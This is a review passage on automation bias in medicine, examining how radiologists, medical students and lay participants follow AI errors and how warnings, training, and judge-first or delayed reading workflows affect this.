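Clinicians defer to AI most often when they are already unsure. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' experiment, three breast radiologists shared the reading of 758 Swedish screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and then with it. After discussing the flagged cases, they missed 39 cancers with AI that they had caught without it, and caught 16 that they had previously missed.

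The radiologists had graded their suspicion of each examination from 1 to 5. Individual readers wrongly withdrew 57 flags in the second round, 54 of them on examinations they had graded 3, the lowest grade that they flagged. They almost never withdrew a flag from an examination graded 4 or 5. The number of invasive cancers detected fell by 15 among those up to 15 mm across and by 6 among larger ones.

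Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also conclude that readers wrongly withdrew flags more often for subtle signs, such as architectural distortion (a disturbed pattern in the breast tissue), than for clearer ones such as calcifications. Their figures for the first readers only weakly support this. Those readers withdrew 29 of 100 flags on examinations with distortion and 8 of 100 on those with calcifications, but 23 of the 29 women and 3 of the 8 turned out to be healthy. Most of the withdrawals were therefore correct, and only six for distortion and five for calcifications were wrong.

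The link with low suspicion is stronger, though it may not all be due to the AI. Radiologists are most likely to change their minds on borderline cases even without AI, and the experiment had no second unaided reading to measure how often that happens.

### What reader studies cannot show

Clinicians can behave differently on a test set than in practice, even without AI. Other radiologists had first read the mammograms in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' experiment during ordinary screening, where they caught 61% of the cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. In the experiment, the readers without AI caught 81% and cleared only 67%. The researchers think these readers gradually realised that cancer was unusually common in the test set and became more suspicious. Part of the difference may also be because the experiment used different radiologists, who had no information about symptoms or past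 biopsies.

With AI, the readers caught 75% of the cancers and cleared 86% of the healthy women. The researchers had set the AI's threshold to suit ordinary screening, so following it brought the readers closer to normal screening practice. Some of the cancers they caught without AI but missed with it may be ones that screening radiologists would ordinarily miss. The same caution applies to Taib and colleagues' result. Without AI, their readers cleared only 21% of the healthy women in the false-mark cases, which suggests that they were unusually ready to recall women. This may have inflated their unaided sensitivity of 71%, the baseline for the reported drop.

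Adjusting the results for a realistic number of cancers corrects the mix of cases but not the effect of the readers' heightened suspicion. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* applied a cancer rate of 0.6% to its test results and estimated 168 recalls per 1,000 screens when a radiologist read first and 208 when the AI did. By comparison, the original Swedish screeners recalled fewer than 2% of the healthy women in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' sample.

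The low prevalence of cancer in real practice could also make over-reliance worse. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites experiments in which accurate computer marks reduced these misses, while inaccurate ones led to more missed cancers. Test sets in which half the cases are cancers are poorly suited to detecting such an effect.

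Mistakes in reader studies also have no consequences for patients, so participants may take less care than they would at work. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, the first report of the pathology experiment, suggest that leaving out patients' clinical background may have had this effect. Knowing that researchers are watching could instead make participants more careful, and these studies do not measure which influence is stronger.

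A few reading sessions also do not show what happens after months of use. Taib and colleagues acknowledge that their readers had little exposure to AI. With practice, a radiologist might learn which lesions an aid tends to miss, or might become complacent. In an editorial on the study, quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represent its own patients, so that it does not depend on readers to notice a decline during routine work.

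## Experiments on written warnings and instructions

Written warnings have had small and inconsistent effects in experiments. The best results come from an experiment in which lay people did a task they could do almost perfectly without help. When the researchers repeated it, the warning made little difference while the AI was in use. Messages aimed at medical students and radiologists have not detectably changed their decisions. But most of those experiments were small or left little room for a warning to improve decisions, so they are weak evidence that warnings never work.

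### Lay people and an invented disease

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants played doctors diagnosing a fictitious disease. Each image showed a tissue sample of dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. A simulated AI displayed "positive" or "negative" above the image (concurrent reading). The AI was right on 50 samples and wrong on 10, and all 10 had the same 60–40 mix of colours. The researchers then switched the AI off and gave participants 25 more samples to see whether they would repeat its errors.

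The participants were not clinicians. The first experiment used 175 university students with an average age of 18.5, and the other two used adults recruited through the online platform Prolific. The task was also very easy. In earlier experiments of this type, people working without AI misclassified 0% to 6% of samples. Participants who doubted the AI could usually get the right answer by looking at the cells, but a radiologist can search a mammogram carefully and still miss the cancer.

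Participants read about the AI once, before they started. In Experiment 1, one group read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", a second read that 80% were correct, and a third got no figure. In Experiments 2 and 3, everyone read that AI recommendations "can help to reduce human error". The warned groups also read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased or recommend the wrong answer.

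The table shows how often each group misclassified three kinds of sample. The last column covers the hardest samples that the AI got right, which had the opposite 60–40 mix. The Experiment 2 figures are averages of two subgroups.

| Group | AI wrong | Same mix, after the AI was off | AI right, hardest samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% | 6% |
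| Experiment 1: no figure | 29% | 19% | 5% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 13.5% | 6% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 29.5% | 27.5% | 6% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% | 3% |
| Experiment 3: no AI at any point | 4% | 6% | 13% |

### Framing the error rate

In Experiment 1, the group told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made the fewest errors when the AI was wrong. This difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the group given no figure, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. The group told that 80% were correct did not differ significantly from either of the others, and no groups differed significantly once the AI was off.

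Vicente and Matute recommend highlighting an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy, but their experiment only weakly supports this. The error-rate message did better than no information and the accuracy message did not, but that doesn't show that the error-rate message was better than the accuracy message. When the researchers compared the two directly, the difference was well within what chance could produce.

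Earlier experiments on how to frame an aid's accuracy had mixed results. Lacson and colleagues found that people looking for a letter among other letters used an aid differently depending on whether it was described as 80% correct or 20% incorrect. In a desert survival exercise, Kim and Song found that people accepted fewer AI suggestions after reading an accuracy rate or an error rate than after reading neither, but it made no difference which one they read.

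It is also unclear why the "20% wrong" message helped, because the uninformed participants already had a fairly good idea of how often the AI erred. At the end, they estimated its error rate at 22% on average, close to the true 17%. The groups told "20% wrong" and "80% correct" guessed 27% and 35%. Yet the uninformed group followed the AI's errors most often, and did so more in the second half than in the first. This result fits well with Guo and colleagues' distinction between knowing how often an AI is right and knowing when to accept its advice. The message may have worked mainly by prompting people to look at the cells, and much less by giving them new information.

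### A general warning and its replication

In Experiment 2, which had 198 participants, the general warning reduced errors from 29.5% to 17% on the samples the AI got wrong. The difference between warned and unwarned participants was significant across the whole experiment. Warned participants were also more likely to report noticing AI errors (93% compared with 82%).

Experiment 3 repeated this with 243 participants, a third of whom worked without AI throughout. This time the warning had almost no effect while the AI was on. On the samples that the AI got wrong, warned participants made errors 32% of the time and unwarned participants 35%, a difference that was not significant. Participants without AI got only 4% of those samples wrong. The AI helped on the hardest samples that it got right, but not enough to make up for the extra errors. Across all 60 samples, both AI-assisted groups misclassified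 6% to 7%, about twice the rate of participants without AI.

The results after the AI was switched off are harder to interpret. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning made participants less likely to carry the AI's errors into their own decisions. They reason that the unwarned group still made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, while the warned group did not. This argument has the same weakness as the one about framing. The warned group's error rate of 15% was halfway between those of the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either.

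The same warning lowered errors by 12.5 percentage points in Experiment 2 and 3 points in Experiment 3, but individual participants varied widely, so chance could explain the difference. The average reduction, weighted by number of participants, is about 8 points. If people without AI would also have erred on about 4% of these samples in Experiment 2, the warning removed roughly half of the harm from the AI's errors in that experiment and a tenth of it in Experiment 3.

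The warnings had no obvious downside. On the hardest samples that the AI got right, the error rates of warned and unwarned participants were within two points of each other. This is some evidence against the prediction that a general warning reduces reliance on good and bad output alike. But the experiments tested that prediction only weakly, because a participant who distrusted a correct recommendation could still reach the same answer by looking at the cells. Distrust should cause more errors when a case is hard to judge without help.

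The warnings may also help less when cases are hard, though the evidence is slight. After the AI was turned off, participants classified five samples that had no correct answer because they contained equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the first two experiments, warned and unwarned participants were about equally likely to classify these samples the way the AI had classified the similar samples it got wrong.

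The AI's errors were false positives for some participants and false negatives for others, and the warning had a similar effect in both groups, with no significant difference. This may not hold when a detection aid misses a lesion. The simulated AI displayed the word "negative" on every case it missed, which gave participants a visible claim to doubt. A detection aid leaves no mark on a lesion it misses, and the reader may not think of the unmarked image as advice.

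*Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians, like lay people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions. The researchers did not tell participants whether the AI had been validated, and they think participants probably assumed it was validated and error-free. If clinicians start with that assumption, a first warning could correct it, but further warnings of the same kind would add little.

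### Medical students and the ChatGPT warning

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested a warning that many people see every day: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the students saw feedback attributed to ChatGPT that explained why the other was correct, and could then change their answer. Half the students saw the warning displayed prominently with the feedback.

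Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% with it. The difference is negligible, but the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, which is compatible with the warning cutting the rate of changes to about 8% or raising it to about 32%. The title's claim that the warnings "fail" is therefore stronger than the result. The researchers found no effect but could not rule out a fairly large one.

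The warning also had little reliance to reduce, because students kept their first diagnosis about 85% of the time even without it. The average weight of advice was 0.15, half the 0.30 that the researchers cite from an earlier meta-analysis. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already gave ChatGPT so little credibility that a warning could not lower it further. Alternatively, the students may have resisted advice from any source because they had already committed to an answer. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations because it used only a judge-first workflow, in which every student answered before seeing the advice. The same warning might reduce reliance more in concurrent reading, where people have no earlier answer to defend.

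The researchers also deliberately made each case ambiguous by including signs of both diagnoses, so ChatGPT's diagnosis was not clearly right or wrong. The trial therefore measured how much the students deferred to the AI, but not whether they deferred at the right times.

Familiarity with the warning could be another reason for the result. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which lists experiments on AI errors and reliance, describes the trial's warning as the standard ChatGPT one. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that people may stop noticing standard disclaimers because they appear with so many answers. The students who saw no warning during the trial had probably seen it many times before. If so, the trial compared seeing the warning again with remembering it, and provides little evidence about how people react the first time they see it.

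Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who had seen the warning explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of those who had not. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It may hint that the warning made some students think harder about the disagreement without changing their decisions.

### Videos and tutorials for radiologists

The medical students rarely followed the AI, but the radiologists in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) often did, so there was much more reliance for a warning to correct. The researchers asked 92 radiologists to grade both breasts in 15 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale. A purported AI system offered a grade for each breast, and 8 of the 30 grades were wrong. Radiologists had to click a button to see the AI's grades, which they did for 84% of mammograms.

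Some of the radiologists first watched one of three videos designed to influence their attitude to AI. One presented AI's potential in medical diagnosis, another its pitfalls and limitations, and the third both. A comparison group watched none. The speakers were authorities in medical AI and imaging, so the negative video was in some ways a stronger warning than a line of text on a screen.

Errors did not differ significantly between the four groups. Across the whole experiment, which also included three groups testing explanations of the AI's grades, radiologists were right 78% of the time when the AI was right and 28% when it was wrong. As in Dratsch and colleagues' study, these two figures come from different cases, so they don't measure how much harm the AI did. But radiologists still gave many wrong grades, which left room for a video to reduce errors.

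The groups were small, however. If the radiologists were spread evenly over the seven groups, each group had about 13 people, and each person saw eight wrong grades. An experiment of this size could detect a very large effect but could easily miss a reduction in errors like the one in Vicente and Matute's second experiment.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also looked for signs that the videos affected how radiologists reached their decisions. About a quarter of the grades that were too low came from radiologists who had seen a correct AI grade and chosen a lower one. In 96% of these cases, the radiologist had not watched the positive video. The researchers take this as a sign that experienced radiologists who lack a positive attitude may spend time trying to disprove correct suggestions, which would be under-reliance and a possible side effect of warnings. But six of the seven groups had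 not watched the positive video, so about 86% of these cases would have come from them even if the videos had no effect. The 10-point difference is weak evidence, especially as the researchers found this pattern by exploring the data.

The videos were about AI in general, and the radiologists may have found them easy to ignore once they had an image and a specific grade to consider. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) gave 20 Dutch radiologists a more task-specific tutorial on an aid that detects and assesses lung nodules on CT scans. The tutorial used three scans to explain the aid's capabilities and common pitfalls, with examples of nodules it had missed and marks where there was no nodule. Half the radiologists also answered four questions about what to expect from the aid and received feedback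 on their answers.

Both tutorials improved the radiologists' understanding of the aid. The radiologists then read seven scans, first alone and then with the aid's output. Adding questions and feedback to the tutorial made no significant difference to how many assessments they changed. Every radiologist received one of the tutorials, so the experiment did not test whether a tutorial is better than none. The radiologists recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's, as in the ChatGPT trial, and they changed the number of nodules they reported in only 27 of 140 assessments.

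### More checking without better decisions

An experiment on hiring suggests that warnings can make people check more without improving their decisions. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 participants, mostly psychology students, to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs with the help of an AI dashboard. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one, and participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

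Some participants read beforehand that similar systems had made errors and that "it is essential to verify the dashboard's assessment by checking all relevant information". This adds an instruction to the warning that AI can make mistakes. On the first job, these participants opened an average of 15 of the more detailed pages, compared with 8 in the control group. On the second, they spent about twice as long reading transcripts of the applicants' answers to a personality test. Most of the other measures of checking did not differ significantly, and with 18 measures in all, some of those that did may have done so by chance.

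The extra checking did not lead to better choices. The warned group chose an average of 4.39 of the five best applicants for each job, while the control group chose 4.10 for the first job and 4.46 for the second. Neither difference was significant. The control group's scores were already close to the maximum, so a harder task might have shown a benefit. Participants who checked more tended to choose better, but they may have been more capable or careful to begin with.

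Warned participants also rated their own decisions more highly, at 4.26 out of 5 versus 3.72 in the control group. Warnings may be harmful in this way, because a clinician who has read one and looked around a little more may feel that they have dealt with the risk, even if they are no better at catching the AI's errors.

A third group read a message about responsibility, which is closer to the wording on medical device labels. It told participants that European data protection law gives applicants the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, that they had to verify the dashboard's assessment, and that they were responsible for the decision. Participants in this group also expected to have to justify their choices afterwards. They felt more responsible than the other groups, but they did not check significantly more than the control group or make better choices.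 The experiment had students do a hiring task, so it is only indirect evidence about clinicians. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that telling radiologists not to rely "solely" on an aid makes them check its output.

Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, tested explanations of AI advice in a game and in a simulated radiology task. The explanations did not reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it. According to Vicente and Matute, participants still followed wrong recommendations even though the researchers had warned them that the advice was not always correct and that they could contradict it. Participants might have followed even more wrong advice without the warning, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

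### Training as a stronger instruction

Training might work better than a line of text because it gives people time to learn how AI fails and to practise checking it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most relevant trial, which ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically.

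The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual diagnostic resources. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group each participant was in, scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

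| Measure | Recommendations without inserted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in reasoning scores is 8.3 to 19.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 14-point average drop is probably smaller than the drop on the cases where the AI was wrong. If the errors did not affect the other three cases, scores fell by about 28 points on the cases with errors.

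Part of that drop is probably the lost benefit of good advice, since the comparison group received correct recommendations. No group worked without AI, so it is unclear how much worse the physicians did than they would have done alone. They were also diagnosing from written cases, which is a different task from finding a lesion in an image.

The trial shows that physicians can still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of AI education, even when they can choose whether to look at it. Because every physician in the trial had received the training, the trial cannot show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have done worse. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to be trained or not, then give both groups the same mix of correct and wrong recommendations.

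The content of training may matter more than its length. Kupfer and colleagues cite experiments on simulated process control in which people who saw an automated system fail during training relied on it less afterwards. They think experiencing a failure can affect behaviour more than reading about one, and suggest deliberately inserting errors into AI systems and pointing out the ones that users miss. In a hospital, this would need a safeguard to keep planted errors out of real patients' reports, so using old cases with known outcomes seems safer.

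They also cite a flight simulation in which people who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system performed better than both a control group and people who were only prompted to verify. This suggests that explaining the bias helped beyond the instruction to verify, though a flight simulation is very different from a radiology reading room.

Seeing failures can also cause too much distrust. Vicente and Matute cite research in which a poor first impression made people reluctant to use an AI at all, so they kept the AI's errors out of the first ten samples in their experiments. Staff at many clinics will have a similar introduction to an aid, because a good aid rarely makes an error in its first few cases. Training with planted errors would give staff a worse first impression, and researchers should test whether staff then reject more of the aid's correct marks.

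### Specific and timely warnings

None of these experiments directly compared a specific warning with a general one. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, the "20% wrong" message reduced errors by 16 points compared with no information, while the general warning reduced them by 12.5 points in one experiment and 3 in a later one. This slightly favours the specific message, but Experiment 1 used students and the others used online participants. The effect of the general warning also varied between experiments almost as much as the effects of the two types of message differed.

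An overall error rate is not very specific either, because it doesn't help people tell which outputs are wrong. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, a message that the AI misclassified samples with a particular mix of colours would have been much more useful, because participants could then have ignored the AI on those 10 samples and trusted it on the other 50. No experiment described here tried such a message.

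A similar warning for a detection aid might name the kinds of lesion or breast tissue that account for most of the cancers it misses. Suppose an aid misses 10 lesions in 100 scans that each contain one, and 7 of the 10 are in the 20 scans of women with dense breast tissue. A reader who responds to a general warning by searching every scan again would find at most one missed lesion for every 10 scans. A reader who searches only the 20 dense scans again would find up to about one missed lesion for every three scans. Searching only those scans also takes much less time, so it seems more realistic for a busy radiologist. The risk is that the reader becomes less careful with the other 80 scans, which contain the remaining three missed lesions.

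The choice of which error rate to report also matters more in screening than in these experiments. Suppose 60 in 10,000 women have cancer, and an aid misses 12 of those cancers and wrongly marks 5% of the healthy women. The aid is wrong for about 5% of women overall, but it misses 20% of cancers. The overall rate mostly reflects false marks, so it could reassure a reader who ought to be worried about missed cancers. The share of cancers missed is more relevant to over-reliance on unmarked images, and reporting that figure probably matters more than whether the label says "misses 20%" or "finds 80%".

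Timing has been studied even less. Vicente and Matute's participants read the message once at the start, as did Kupfer and colleagues'. The medical students saw theirs with the advice, which should be a better moment to influence a decision, but it had no detectable effect. These studies can't show which timing works better, because they also differed in the task, the participants and the amount of reliance to reduce. Kupfer and colleagues recommend reminding people regularly that the system can fail, but people may stop noticing reminders that appear too often. A warning that appears only on the kinds of case where the aid is known to be weak would be specific and timely, and readers would see it less often.

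A warning about an aid's weaknesses would have to be accurate. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair AI model when it came with an explicit warning about bias. Similarly, if radiologists are told that an aid is poor at finding cancers in dense tissue, but the maker has since fixed the problem, they could reject correct marks there. Makers would need to retest the aid and revise the warning after each software update.

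## Experiments on the order of reading and forced review

Changing when people see an AI's answer can make them follow fewer of its errors, but it has done little to improve their overall accuracy, partly because they also tend to gain less from the AI when it is right. In the experiment closest to detection work, which involved 19 veterinary radiologists, those who had to record a decision before seeing the AI's findings almost never changed it afterwards. In other experiments, people who judged first did change their answers, sometimes for the worse.

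### Four ways to time the AI output

Anchoring is the tendency to adjust too little from the first piece of information one receives. Suppose a radiologist would put the chance of cancer at 20% from the image alone. If the AI's score of 80% is already on the screen, the radiologist may start from 80% and come down only to 60%.

Concurrent reading does nothing to prevent this. Three other designs are meant to let the clinician form an impression before the AI output can influence it.

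| Design | What happens, in order | Why it might reduce anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent reading | The case and the AI output appear together. The clinician decides. | It has no feature for this. |
| Judge-first workflow | The case appears alone. The clinician records a decision. The AI output appears, and the clinician keeps or revises the decision. | The AI cannot influence the first decision. |
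| AI on request | The case appears alone. The clinician can open the AI output at any point, or never. The clinician decides. | The clinician may already have a view before asking. |
| Forced delay | The case appears alone. The software shows the AI output after a fixed wait. The clinician decides. | The clinician has time to form a view. |

Only the judge-first workflow guarantees that the clinician has committed to an answer before the AI output appears. With AI on request, a clinician can click at once, which makes the reading concurrent. The radiologists in Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' study had to click to see the AI's grades, and they usually did. A clinician who is confident but wrong may also never request the output, and so miss a correct mark. During a forced delay, the clinician can simply look away until the output arrives. The delay could also add a lot to reading time, since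 radiologists in one of the eye-tracking experiments took only about 30 seconds to read a whole mammogram.

Judging first also makes the clinician's own answer a new anchor. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents rated mammograms alone, then reassessed them four weeks later with both the AI output and their original ratings available. The researchers caution that any changes therefore show how residents reassess an earlier opinion, not how they would read independently with AI.

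### Cognitive forcing in a nutrition task

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied cognitive forcing to decisions made with AI. The idea came from research on diagnostic errors, where examples include checklists and diagnostic time-outs. They argue that people rarely examine each AI recommendation and instead rely on a general impression of the AI's competence when deciding whether to follow it. An explanation won't help if people don't think about it, so the researchers looked for designs that would make them think.

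Their analysis covered 199 people recruited online, none of them chosen for expertise. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended replacements and explained them, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

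Some participants had no AI. Others saw the AI's recommendation and explanation immediately, and one version added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The three cognitive forcing designs showed the recommendation only on request, after participants had made their own judgment, or after a 30-second delay. Each participant answered 12 scored questions with each of two designs. The table shows the results for picking the ingredient to remove, with the three forcing designs combined.

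| Measure | No AI | AI shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by a statistically significant 16 percentage points and removed a little under half of the harm from the AI's errors. Participants who had to think first still did far worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

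Cognitive forcing did not improve accuracy overall. Because the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, the averages in the table imply that participants picked the correct ingredient on about 72% of those questions when they saw the AI immediately and about 67% with cognitive forcing. This calculation is rough because the published averages are adjusted for differences between participants. But it suggests that the loss of about 5 points on these questions offset most of the 19-point gain on the quarter where the AI was wrong.

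The reduction in over-reliance was also less clear for the complete decision, which included choosing the replacement. When the AI was wrong, participants followed its full recommendation 26% of the time with cognitive forcing and 30% without it, a difference that chance could explain. They made the right decision on 9% of these questions with cognitive forcing and 3% without it.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs. Their experiment therefore supports making people think before they accept advice, but it does not support choosing a judge-first workflow over a delay or a button.

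The researchers conclude that people liked the most effective designs least. The average ratings give only weak support for this. Participants rated their willingness to use the system frequently at 3.62 out of 5 with cognitive forcing and 3.78 when the AI's advice appeared immediately, and the difference was not significant. They did rate the forcing designs as significantly more complex. A correlation gives stronger support, since participants who liked and trusted a system less tended to do better when its AI was wrong. However, people who notice an AI's mistakes have a good reason to like it less, so the correlation doesn't show that a design has to be unpleasant to be effective.

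The researchers also measured participants' need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. The two groups' gains were closer on the simpler part of the task, picking the ingredient to remove, at 21 points for the high group and 17 for the low group.

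### Veterinary radiologists reading X-rays

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the order of reading on 19 veterinary radiologists doing something close to their normal work. The radiologists worked for Mars, a pet healthcare company, and had a median of nine years' experience. Each read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present in each one. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and put a red flag beside those it scored at 60% or more.

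Eleven radiologists saw the AI's scores and flags while reading the images. The other eight recorded a full set of answers first, then clicked to reveal the AI's scores and flags and could revise their answers. The researchers took the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the correct answer and deliberately chose images on which those radiologists had often disagreed.

| Measure | Concurrent reading | Judge-first workflow |
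|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Jump in reporting at the flag threshold | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

The two-point difference in agreement was statistically significant by the researchers' fairly lenient standard, but agreement is a poor measure here. The AI flagged only 11% of the findings, so a radiologist who marked everything absent would have agreed with it 89% of the time. Overall accuracy is a poor measure for the same reason. Only 7% of the findings were present, so marking everything absent would have been 93% accurate, which is better than either group did.

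The jump at the threshold is more informative. A finding that the AI scores at 59% should be almost as likely to be real as one it scores at 61%, but only the second gets a red flag. If radiologists report the second much more often, the flag is probably influencing them. Concurrent readers reported 20% of findings scored just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Judge-first readers reported 25% and 40%. Fogliato and colleagues fitted a model to all the scores and estimated the jump at 24 percentage points for concurrent readers and 11 for judge-first readers.

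Even the smaller jump probably overstates the flag's influence on judge-first readers. After seeing the AI output, they added only about 4% of the flagged findings they had assessed. Most of their jump must already have been in the answers they gave before any flag appeared, perhaps because findings above the threshold were easier to see. The difference between the two groups is a better measure of the effect of showing flags from the start.

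The figures for readers' accuracy when the AI was right or wrong cover only findings on which experts usually agree, where the reference answers are most reliable. Readers who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's output were four points more accurate when the AI was wrong and two points less accurate when it was right. This pattern would be expected if judging first weakens the AI's influence whether it is right or wrong. With so few radiologists, though, the four-point gain could easily be due to chance.

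The two-point loss came from judge-first readers reporting more findings that were absent. When the AI correctly left a finding unflagged, they reported it 6% of the time, compared with 4% for concurrent readers. When the AI correctly flagged a finding, judge-first readers missed it less often (8% compared with 11%). These differences are also small and uncertain, but they do not suggest that judging first led radiologists to overlook lesions the AI had found.

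Anchoring seemed to depend on how serious a finding was. When the AI flagged a finding that did not need urgent care, concurrent readers reported it 76% of the time and judge-first readers 65%. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues, who made this comparison only after seeing the main results, think the radiologists may have worked harder on critical findings. Serious findings may still be prone to anchoring. The breast screening readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment were looking for cancer, and their sensitivity still fell sharply when the AI missed it.

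Judging first did not measurably slow the radiologists down, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But individual averages ranged from just over one minute to more than six, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Judge-first readers did feel slower. When asked whether the AI had made them faster, they gave an average rating of 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 among concurrent readers.

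### When readers refuse to revise

The eight readers who judged first made 10,560 judgements and revised 70 of them after seeing the AI output. In 47 of these revisions they added a finding that the AI had flagged, and in 18 they withdrew a finding that the AI had not flagged. They changed their answers in only about 5% of the cases where they had initially disagreed with the AI. In Kıyak and colleagues' trial, medical students changed about 15% of their diagnoses after receiving ChatGPT's feedback.

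When radiologists see the AI output only after judging the image themselves, rejecting a new flag is easier than accepting it. Rejecting it requires no action because the original answer stands, while accepting it means reopening a case they had mentally finished and admitting a possible miss. Fogliato and colleagues cite research on confirmation bias and on people's reluctance to abandon something they have put effort into, as well as evidence that people feel more regret when they reverse a decision, even if the reversal improves the outcome. A reader who wants to save effort may accept a flag in concurrent reading but dismiss the same flag after judging the image first.

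This can waste most of the benefit of a good aid. In the earlier hypothetical set of 100 scans, the reader found 80 lesions alone and disagreed with the AI on 22 scans. If that reader switched to the AI's answer in a random 5% of the disagreements, the expected total would be between 80 and 81 lesions, compared with 90 if the reader always deferred to the AI.

However, not all of the veterinary radiologists' refusals were mistakes. Only 52% of the AI's flags matched the majority view of the other radiologists, so a reader who dismissed a flag had a fair chance of being right. The images were also unusually ambiguous. Radiologists might revise more often if they knew from experience that an aid's flags were usually correct.

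Other results fit the idea that judge-first readers paid less attention to the AI. They called it useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% among concurrent readers, and often spent little time on its output. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion on findings the AI had not flagged. For critical findings, they wanted one 9% of the time, compared with 22% for concurrent readers. This comparison is shaky because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. If it holds, showing the AI's findings from the start may sometimes make a disagreement more productive, because the reader treats it as a reason to check.

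### Judging first and then giving way

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, found that many people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment started with the right answer, then moved away from it when the AI was wrong.

Their participants, lay people recruited online, read witness statements about criminal cases and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. One group gave a judgement before seeing the AI's rating, then confirmed or modified that rating. The other group confirmed or modified the AI's rating first, then gave a judgement with the rating hidden.

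The first experiment had 150 participants and three cases, and the AI was wrong on the last one. The table shows how many participants judged that case correctly at each step.

| Group | Judging without the AI's rating on screen | Confirming or modifying the AI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Judged first | 66% | 43% |
| Saw the AI first | 37% | 34% |

The large gap in the middle column shows that a wrong AI rating can still affect people after it has left the screen. It doesn't show that judging first leads to better final decisions, because the judge-first group had not yet seen the AI's rating. The last column compares the two workflows more fairly, and the difference there was well within what chance could produce. In a second experiment, with 260 participants and three AI errors in nine cases, 31% of the judge-first group and 30% of the other group handled all three errors correctly when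 the AI's rating was present.

In the first experiment, only 10 of the 74 people who judged first adopted the AI's wrong rating, as did 15 of the 76 who saw the AI first. Most of the other errors were "medium" ratings, which 32 people in the judge-first group chose. The AI seems to have made them unsure without convincing them. Radiologists have less room to hedge, because they must eventually decide whether to recall a woman for more tests.

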